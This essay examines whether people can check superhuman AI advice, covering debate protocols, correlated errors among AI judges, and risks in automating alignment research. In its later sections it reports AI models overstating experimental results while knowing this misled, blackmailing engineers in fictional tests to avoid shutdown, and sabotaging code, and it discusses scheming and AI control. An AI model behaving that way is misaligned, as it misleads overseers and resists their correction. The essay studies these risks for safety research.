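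Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Combining people's votes with different weights raised their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no method of combining AI judges helped significantly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format closer to what honest systems would do. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five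 pairings are too few to establish a rule. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how well debate works as the judge falls further behind the debaters. The researchers measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead makes a player a ten-to-one favourite. Two models argued opposite sides of a question, and a third, which could be weaker or stronger, picked a winner. On the main set of questions, more capable judges chose correctly more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But the researchers estimated from these trends that debate would succeed only 51.7 per cent of the time across a 400-point gap, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This estimate already allows for intermediate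 AI overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, wherever they would improve the odds.

A superintelligence could be much more than 400 points ahead of any human judge. However, the estimate is probably too pessimistic for honest systems, because one debater always had to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it could, while an aligned system could concede.

The experiments with assigned sides were also easier than real checking in one respect, because one side always argued for the right answer. If every system wrongly believes that the wheat bacterium dies within weeks without wheat roots, no honest debater will say otherwise. People could order one system to argue that the bacterium survives, but that system would still have to find the evidence.

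### Errors that nobody can locate

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the error. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding which one may take more computing power than either debater has.

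The opponent can only guess where to look. If every claim splits into ten parts and one is false, an opponent guessing at random through three rounds will reach the error in one debate out of a thousand.

An honest designer wouldn't do this on purpose, but a safety argument with thousands of steps could contain such an error by accident. An accidental error would be harder to deal with in one way, because there may be no sign that it exists. In the prime number example, the quick test at least shows that there is an error somewhere.

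The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets the critic express doubt without locating the error:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn.
4. After several rounds they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.
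5. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. These show up when its probabilities in one round don't fit those in the next, or when the last one doesn't fit the person's judgement.

Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the prover gains very little from hiding a false claim among true ones.

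Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest prover can win, and that an estimator can hold its own against a dishonest one without vastly more computing power. The result rests on several conditions:

- *The prover knows the answers.* An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller question correctly.
- *The argument is stable.* Small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the conclusion.
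- *People judge the final claims correctly.* The proof treats human judgement as the truth.
- *The guarantee is an average.* Training should lead to correct answers to most questions, but the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

Stability is a hard condition for safety arguments to meet. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that enough are wrong to overturn the majority is at most 4 per cent, however the errors are related. But an argument that the wheat bacterium can't spread might require 100 possible routes all to be closed. If there is a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about each route, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one route is open is 63 per cent. It could be as high as 100 per cent if no two errors ever occur together. The protocol may therefore reject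 such an argument even when it is correct. This is cautious, but it would leave many safe inventions unapproved.

A hidden gap violates the first condition and may violate the third. The prover sincerely believes a false claim, and the person at the end may believe it too. If the last question is whether soil microbes exchange genes in any other way, and scientists know of no other way, the person will give the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems that remain. Their own work shows that an honest error can survive in a careful argument. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how they defined stability, and three of them later found and corrected the mistake.

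A guarantee about average performance is also of limited use when a single mistake could be disastrous. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a slightly superhuman system doing research inside a company is safe. The developer would have to show that the system rarely makes mistakes and that mistakes at that rate couldn't cause unacceptable outcomes. The second claim is plausible for thousands of small research tasks that people can redo, but much harder to defend for an organism that farmers release once and can't remove.

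Honest designers could make their errors easier to locate by presenting their arguments differently. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) proposes adding a "blueprint" to each scientific paper that lists its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows how they depend on one another. A reviewer could then check each link without reconstructing the whole argument from prose. As with a written world model, critics could challenge any listed assumption, but not one the designer didn't know it was making.

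### Shared blind spots

Using more checkers seems likely to catch flaws that one would miss. If each of *n* checkers independently misses a flaw with probability *q*, the chance that all of them miss it is qⁿ. With five checkers that each miss 30 per cent of flaws, this is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent.

But the checkers may share a blind spot, an error they all miss for the same reason. Let *s* be the chance that a flaw lies in it. Then the chance that all of them miss the flaw is

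s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

If *s* is 5 per cent, five checkers miss the flaw 5.2 per cent of the time.

| Number of checkers | Chance that all miss the flaw, with no shared blind spot | Chance that all miss it, if *s* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

Adding more checkers can never bring the figure below *s*. With five checkers, halving the blind spot would reduce the figure to 2.7 per cent, which is lower than any number of extra checkers of the same kind could bring it.

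A competent designer makes this worse because it removes the flaws it can see before anyone else looks. Suppose the designer has the same abilities and blind spot as the checkers. It misses 33.5 per cent of flaws, including the 5 per cent in the blind spot, so blind-spot flaws make up about 15 per cent of those it misses. If five more checkers then examine the design, about 15 per cent of the flaws that reach them will get past all five, three times the figure in the table. An aligned superintelligence would check its own work thoroughly, so the flaws that remained would mostly be the kind that similar systems miss.

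### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. When one model graded another, it often marked a wrong answer as correct because it had made the same mistake.

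Researchers often express this overlap as a number of "effective votes",

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and *n* judges count as *n*. If the judges always err together, *ρ* is 1 and they count as one. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer and older models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar measurement for AI judges that check labels on products sold online.

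| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |
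| Combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |

In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for independent judges. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and a third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

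The three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were each 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers don't know why. The blind spot formula suggests one possible reason. If better training reduces *q* from 30 to 3 per cent but leaves *s* at 5 per cent, the share of a checker's misses that lie in the blind spot rises from 15 to 64 per cent, even though the checker now misses only about 8 per cent of flaws instead of 33.5 per cent. Highly correlated errors therefore don't justify choosing weaker checkers, though they do make agreement between checkers weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

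These measurements come from short tasks with known answers. Nobody has shown that the same correlations hold when models look for flaws in a complicated design, and honest critics with enough time might miss fewer of the same flaws.

### What real diversity would require

Superficial differences between checkers don't seem to help much. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, judges with different prompts still shared many errors, and a copy of a model trained from a different random start added only 0.11 effective votes. Similarly, a new network design did not protect a Go program from the ring attack.

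Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Errors by leading models and errors by small models had an average correlation of only 0.07. The mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate by majority vote than the three leading models alone, at 91.5 per cent compared with 93.3. But checkers looking for flaws don't have to vote. If a weak checker raises one correct objection that the strong ones missed, a person can investigate it, and its other objections only take time to dismiss.

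For the wheat bacterium, checkers would need to differ in what they know and how they work:

- *Data.* One system could learn mainly from field records of past invasions by plants and microbes, and another from laboratory genetics.
- *Methods.* A simulation built from known biology might fail in different places from a model trained on examples, as physics-based and AI weather models do.
- *Instruments.* Researchers could sequence DNA from the soil around a trial field. This might reveal genes moving between microbes by a route that no theory includes.
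- *Human experts.* People saw the danger to KataGo's rings that the program missed, and they seem to err more independently than models do. On Kohli's measure, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the test, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

Of these, only new measurements could reliably reveal a process nobody has discovered, because AI systems and experts that learn from existing science all share its gaps. Human experts might also become less independent if they learned most of their biology from the same AI.

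Checkers can also lose their independence by talking to one another. Carro and colleagues had groups of AI judges discuss their answers. When the judges were similar, a minority that was right yielded to the majority more often than a minority that was wrong. The opposite happened in diverse groups. It therefore seems sensible to collect each checker's objections before it sees the others'.

Researchers can partly measure how often checkers make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers and recording which mistakes they share. For designs, researchers could adapt a trial Leike recommends, in which someone plants a subtle flaw in a piece of work and evaluators try to find it, with or without AI assistance. If a panel of checkers caught all 300 planted flaws, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 per cent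 on the rate at which the whole panel misses a flaw.

However, this bound applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and somebody has to know about a flaw to plant it. A harder test would copy the cyclone experiment by leaving something out of the training data. For example, developers could train several checkers without any mention of the reactions on ice clouds that speed up ozone loss, then ask them to assess CFCs. If they all approved the gases, or all predicted only a slow loss of ozone, that would be direct evidence of a shared blind spot. The test would be expensive, because developers would have to remove every trace of the discovery and train each checker from scratch. They would also have to repeat it with many discoveries to get a useful estimate of *s*, and even then, processes that people have already discovered may be easier to infer than undiscovered ones.

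## Could an aligned AI build an unsafe successor by mistake?

The next AI system is probably the most discussed example of a technology that people may be unable to verify. Christiano's list of an aligned assistant's possible errors included building an unaligned AI by accident, and companies already let models do some of the building. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves.)

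Unlike a faulty soil bacterium, a faulty successor may have goals of its own. An honest mistake by an aligned AI could therefore produce the hostile goals that most research on AI risk is about.

### Alignment work that only looks right

"AI control" researchers develop safety measures that should hold even if a model is trying to subvert them. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that this deals with only a small part of the danger. The first systems able to transform research probably won't kill everyone, whatever their motives. Superintelligence is the greater threat, and the most important job of those earlier systems is to work out how to align it. Wentworth expects the typical path to disaster to look like this:

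1. A company builds an AI of roughly human ability that greatly speeds up research.
2. The company's safety team asks this AI how to align a superintelligence.
3. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
4. The team can't try the proposal out on a superintelligence without risking the catastrophe it wants to prevent.
5. The team wrongly concludes that it has solved the problem, and the company builds the superintelligence.

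An aligned AI could make this mistake without any deception, and some obvious precautions might not prevent it. Researchers could ask the AI to attack its own proposal, but it is easier to find arguments that satisfy those researchers than to find a real solution. They could confirm that the AI isn't scheming, but an honest AI can still be wrong. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) summarises this as two routes to disaster, scheming and slop, and adds a third, in which people fail to stop moderately superhuman AIs even though their bad goals are plain to see.

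An aligned AI would not produce some of what Wentworth calls slop. For example, it would not flatter the team with clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas, because it would be trying to help. But it could still produce slop if a hidden gap in its understanding of how training shapes a mind led it to believe its own mistaken proposal.

A reader in the discussion of the post objected that people would also test these AIs on problems that are easy to check, such as old puzzles in physics or biology. Someone replied that the same AIs would make checkable breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment. Where evaluators can't check the work, training rewards whatever appeals to their biases. This is close to Wei's verifier's law, and AI's checkable progress in mathematics fits the prediction about breakthroughs. The prediction about alignment is harder to confirm, because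 people would have to recognise bad alignment work.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth sees a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work over to AI. Wentworth does not expect this to usually work, however, because people who delegate work, like people who buy refrigerators, often don't know what to look for.

### What people can check by results

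Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improves | Making a model flatter users less often |
| "Normal science" | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether supervision by a weak model can bring out a stronger model's abilities |
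| "Conceptual research" | They think and argue about it | Judging whether a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, has left out a serious danger |

The categories depend on whether people can check the work, not on how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

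Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and a much weaker one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future. Alignment researchers can also run experiments at computer speed and look inside a model far more easily than neuroscientists can look inside a brain. AI could then use experimental work to improve methods for judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could reproduce them with the AI's help.

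The immediate goal would be an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. He thinks people have "a real shot" at this, though there are many ways to fail.

An AI's work is easier to check if the AI has good intentions. A manager's review might catch every innocent bug in an employee's code but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so evidence that the employee is honest makes a clean review more reassuring. However, people also need evidence that an AI is competent at work they can't judge, and they would have to get it from the AI's performance on easier work. If an AI trained on problems of difficulty 1 also does well at difficulty 2, that is some evidence that it will do well at difficulty 3. The inference fails if problems of difficulty 3 require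 a skill that the easier ones do not.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that researchers can rely so heavily on experiments. They assume that the AI doing the research is not scheming. The AI's final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming either. Nobody can measure this probability directly, so researchers run experiments on stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. Carlsmith also accepts that combining such evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual work.

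The evidence is hard to combine because the same assumption may lie behind many results. Suppose people start with a 20 per cent suspicion that the next system is scheming, then read ten papers with reassuring results. Each paper was certain to be reassuring if the system is honest, and had a 50 per cent chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the suspicion should fall to about 0.02 per cent. But if all ten depend on the same assumption and were bound to agree with each other, they count as one paper, and the suspicion should fall only to 11 per cent. People who treated the ten as independent would then be far too confident, even if every paper were accurate.

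Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to spot than mistakes in research done by humans. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a secret test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

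Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by trying again. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments and theory corrected them. Developers may not get to try again with a much more capable AI, because the decisive test of its alignment may be releasing it. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts alignment research with research on making AI more capable, where developers can measure progress by revenue and recover from a failure. Developers might therefore automate capabilities research first, and have more powerful systems to align before they have good ways of aligning them.

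### How good AI research was in 2026

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

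One question was how to detect when a model is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent tried some signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". It would be the same mistake to declare a model safe after trying six ways of detecting scheming and finding nothing.

The agents do not seem to have been cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results, and the agents readily dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. They mainly lacked judgement. They abandoned ambitious ideas after small tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

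AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the one about the signals. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This suggests AI may recognise bad research before it can do good research, which would help people check work on a successor. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have accepted a good one. There were also only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

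*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, or 35 per cent on a generous reading, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that seemed to remember the published method did better but still did not match it.

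Both models' write-ups overstated their success. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that chance would make a useless method look better, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. This is closer to misconduct than to honest error, so it is weak evidence about how an aligned system would behave. But an honest researcher could also report the best of several runs without seeing the problem. If a method does nothing and its results vary randomly, the best of ten runs will on average look about 1.5 standard deviations better than the method really is. The optimizer's curse inflates the best of ten equally good plans in the same way.

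Research on alignment training shows how a faulty successor could pass its tests. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic researchers found in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits, so anyone who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. After training on invented cases of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Other training carried over better. Teaching a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, and training on documents about how Claude should act and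 stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

Such successes seem patchy. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

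Anthropic has also used AI systems as automated researchers on ten of these failures, and described the results as "early positive signals". But the company measured success with tests that only stand in for real behaviour, and did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If they don't, a successor could lose them while learning something else.

### A chain of small steps

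More optimistic people reply that an aligned system could help align one that is only slightly more capable, which could then help align the next, so nobody has to align a superintelligence in one step. People could look for errors between steps. A new model is also less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor could help shape its values early on. And AI is getting better at research, with progress that Owen and Bye themselves call "exceptionally fast", so the failures of 2026 may soon be out of date.

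A simple calculation shows what this plan depends on. Suppose it takes ten steps to reach superintelligence, each step is sound with probability 0.95, and the steps are independent. The chance that all ten are sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The chance rises to 78 per cent if people catch and correct half of the errors before the next system starts work, and to 95 per cent if they catch and correct nine-tenths.

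Smaller steps help only if each one is much safer. Twenty steps with a 2.5 per cent risk each give a 60 per cent chance that all are sound, about the same as ten steps with a 5 per cent risk each. If the risk per step falls to 1.25 per cent, the chance for twenty steps rises to 78 per cent.

A later system might also repair an error that everyone missed at the time. Let *sₙ* be the chance that the system is sound after *n* steps, and *r* the chance that the next step repairs an unsound one. Then

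sₙ₊₁ = 0.95sₙ + r(1 − sₙ).

| Chance that a step repairs an earlier error (*r*) | System is sound after 10 steps | System is sound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 73% | 67% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% |

A long enough chain is almost certain to fail if no one repairs unsound systems. If an unsound system has a chance r of being repaired at each step, the chance that the latest system is sound settles at r/(r + 0.05) as the chain grows. The chance of repair therefore matters at least as much as the quality of each step, as long as an unsound system does no irreversible harm before someone repairs it.

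The chance of repairing a mistake probably depends on what kind of mistake it is. A successor that is well-meaning but ignorant of something has a reason to look for the gap, and may be better at finding it than its predecessor was. If the mistake gives the successor different goals, it has a reason to keep them and hide them. The chance of repair could then be close to zero, because people and older AI systems would have to find the error while a more capable system worked against them. Bowkis and colleagues add that if a successor will do alignment research, it must be aligned and people must also be able to judge its research well enough to assess the system after it.

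The steps are unlikely to be independent. If they all rest on the same assumption, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten are sound could be as high as 95 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if they were independent. But if the assumption is false, every system in the chain may share it, and none will have a reason to correct the others.

Checking may also get harder as the systems improve. If people catch 90 per cent of errors in the first five steps but only 10 per cent in the last five, the chance that all ten steps are sound is about 77 per cent. Nearly all the remaining risk is in the last five steps, when the systems are most powerful.

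Rapid progress helps this plan by giving people better AI researchers, but it can also hurt it by making each step larger. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured, a system built six months after another could complete tasks about three times as long. They also find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so developers may not know how large a step they have taken.

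Developers can stop between steps, which farmers can't do once a bacterium is spreading. They could keep a new system inside the company while they study it. One reader of Wentworth's post also hopes that AIs short of superintelligence will produce convincing evidence that going further is dangerous. If an aligned system couldn't work out how to make its successor safe, it would say so, and people would know not to build it. A hidden gap is more dangerous because the system would sincerely report success.

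## When should people act on advice that nobody can check?

Suppose an AI proposes a new design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument that no physicist can follow. If people approve the design, they may discover a mistake only from the damage it does, but rejecting every design they don't understand would mean permanently giving up a large share of what the AI could do for them. Christiano described this dilemma in a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*.

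Christiano expected this problem to arise long before AI matches people at everything, because AI's abilities are uneven. He hoped debate between AI systems would let people see why a design was good, but he doubted that someone who knows no calculus could judge a debate between two quantum physicists. He also thought society has a poor record of bridging such large gaps in expertise. If debate and other methods of checking fail, people still have to decide whether to act on the advice.

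People can sensibly use a technology they don't understand if they have some other reason to trust it. Refusing every such technology would have deprived people of useful ones like aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. This was fairly safe because patients felt the benefit within hours and could stop taking the drug.

### Relying on experts

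Most of what anyone believes about science rests on somebody else's word. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that such beliefs can be rational. A layperson may be unable to do an expert's research, judge the expert's evidence or even understand it, but can still rationally believe the expert's claim, given good reason to think that the expert has good reason to believe it. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, since each of them could check a smaller share of that knowledge.

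Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1980s paper on "charmed" particles, which 99 physicists produced using an accelerator at Stanford. They and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years building equipment and another 50 collecting data, then examined over two million pictures to find 47 relevant events. Many of the physicists would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggests that perhaps only the group, and no individual, knew the result.

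This gives less support for approving the AI's accelerator than it seems to, because someone on the Stanford team understood each part of the work. Hardwig says a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. If only the AI can follow the argument, the chain ends with the AI, and no human expert along the way can catch a mistake. Hardwig also says laypeople can raise objections but must let experts judge them. A biologist who worried that the wheat bacterium might pass its genes to other microbes would have to take that worry to the system that designed the bacterium. If the system had a hidden gap there, it would sincerely dismiss the objection.

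Hardwig says laypeople may reject an expert's opinion if the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering up for colleagues. An aligned system would give people none of these reasons for doubt. But Hardwig accepts that a layperson can choose an expert carefully and still be misled, because even the best experts are sometimes wrong.

Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes Hardwig's further claim that an expert's word gives a layperson no evidence for what the expert says. The dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to build an accelerator, who needs to know how likely the advice is to be right. A reliable expert's opinion helps them judge that, whether or not philosophers call it evidence.

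### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that laypeople can often find reasons to trust one expert more than another, and lists five kinds of evidence they can use. All five are harder to apply to a superintelligence than to a human expert.

| Evidence | What it can show about a human expert | Why it may miss a superintelligence's hidden gap |
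|---|---|---|
| Arguments with a rival | Whether the expert can answer objections | The system may out-argue its critics even when it is wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether others reached the same view | Similar systems may share a blind spot |
| Credentials and ratings | Whether qualified people judge the expert competent | People can certify only the skills they know how to test |
| Interests and biases | Whether the expert has a motive to mislead | Good motives do not supply missing knowledge |
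| Track record | How often the expert has been right | Past tasks may not have needed the missing skill |

Goldman's account of arguments shows why people might trust the system too much. Most of an expert's premises are "esoteric", meaning a layperson can't tell whether they are true. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, the layperson can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression. A superintelligence might answer every objection people could think of in 99 per cent of cases where it was right and 95 per cent of cases where it was wrong. Winning the argument would then multiply the odds that it was right by only 99/95, or about 1.04.

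Agreement among advisers can also be uninformative. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. Agreement among copies of one AI system could similarly add no evidence, even if no copy defers to another.

A track record is usually better evidence, because anybody can eventually check some claims that only experts could assess when they were made. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse. Few people can calculate when one will happen, but everyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. People who have watched astronomers get many eclipses right have good reason to believe the next prediction.

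In some subjects, laypeople cannot test for expertise, either directly or through a linked subject where they can. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls these subjects "cognitive islands". A driver can tell whether a mechanic has fixed the car, but recognising good moral or artistic judgement may require good judgement of one's own. Nguyen adds that someone who picks a bad adviser in such a subject may adopt the adviser's mistakes and then choose even worse advisers.

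People can check an accelerator design by testing whether the beam reaches the intended energy, so accelerator design is not a cognitive island. A forecast of what a microbe will do over thirty years is much closer to one, because people can't fully check it until the thirty years are up. The same system could therefore have a long public record in physics and almost none in soil ecology.

### Can an AI be an authority?

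Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust an AI as they trust a human expert. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, points to a widely accepted view that modern science needs trust between researchers, and that people can trust only agents who can be held accountable. Opaque AI does not fit this view. *Of Opaque Oracles* gives AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of an opaque system that scientists can rely on without that kind of trust.

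Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority even if it is not literally an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* argues that people should place their trust in the combination of a person and the AI they use. This makes sense for a doctor who can overrule an AI's diagnosis, but it gives little reassurance if the person can't judge the AI's advice.

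Accountability also matters less for an aligned system. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, writes that people accept human researchers' explanations partly because researchers have reputations to lose and colleagues can question or punish them. Those pressures discourage dishonesty and carelessness, which an aligned system would try to avoid anyway, but they would not give it knowledge it lacked.

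Reliability matters more when the concern is honest error. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can justifiably trust an opaque computer simulation if they have evidence that it usually gives correct results. This evidence can include checks against mathematics and measurements, tests of whether small changes alter the results, the program's past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Karin Jongsma later made a similar argument about medical AI. But a radically new invention has no past successes or failures, and there may be few measurements to compare with the system's forecasts.

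*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers how much weight users should give an AI that is more reliable than they are. On one view, called "preemptionism", users should replace their own reasons with the AI's verdict. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and the user 60 per cent, a user who substitutes their own answer in a random tenth of cases lowers overall accuracy to about 95 per cent.

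Lange thinks this view goes too far. People may assume that a successful AI has considered everything they know, and experts who always defer may lose the skill to notice mistakes. On Lange's preferred view, users should normally defer but should withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
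- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI has plausibly not considered.

A hidden gap might trigger only the condition about questions outside the AI's validated field, because nobody has noticed a recurring error, similar systems agree, and people don't know the missing fact. But almost any radically new technology raises such questions, so this condition would also apply to most of the inventions people want from a superintelligence. Lange asks for stricter standards when the stakes are high but does not quantify them.

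### From one field to another

It can be unclear where a validated field ends, because skills that go together in people may not go together in an AI. A human who can design an accelerator has almost certainly learned about radiation shielding, but an AI might not have. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano says that beating people at chess takes far less computation than an insect's brain performs, and that a mind no smarter than a crow but specialised for science might outdo human scientists. Such a system could make many discoveries that give people little evidence about its judgement in other fields.

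Even within a single prediction, a good record on one part can fail to carry over to another. Mo cites a 2025 analysis that compared predictions by AlphaFold3, a successor to AlphaFold2, with 74 structures from a family of cell receptors. The program predicted the receptors' overall shape accurately but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. A drug designer needs to know where the drug will bind, so they could be badly misled by the program's success with the overall shape.

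A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *t* be the chance that a new task needs only skills that the record has tested. If the system is right with probability *a* on such tasks and *b* on others, the chance that its advice is right is

p = ta + (1 − t)b.

Suppose *a* is 99.99 per cent, *b* is 50 per cent and *t* is 95 per cent. Then *p* is about 97.5 per cent. Making the system perfect at everything in its record would hardly change *p*. For *p* to reach 99.9 per cent, people would need to be at least 99.8 per cent sure that the task did not depend on an untested skill, and they can't become that sure by extending the record in the old field.

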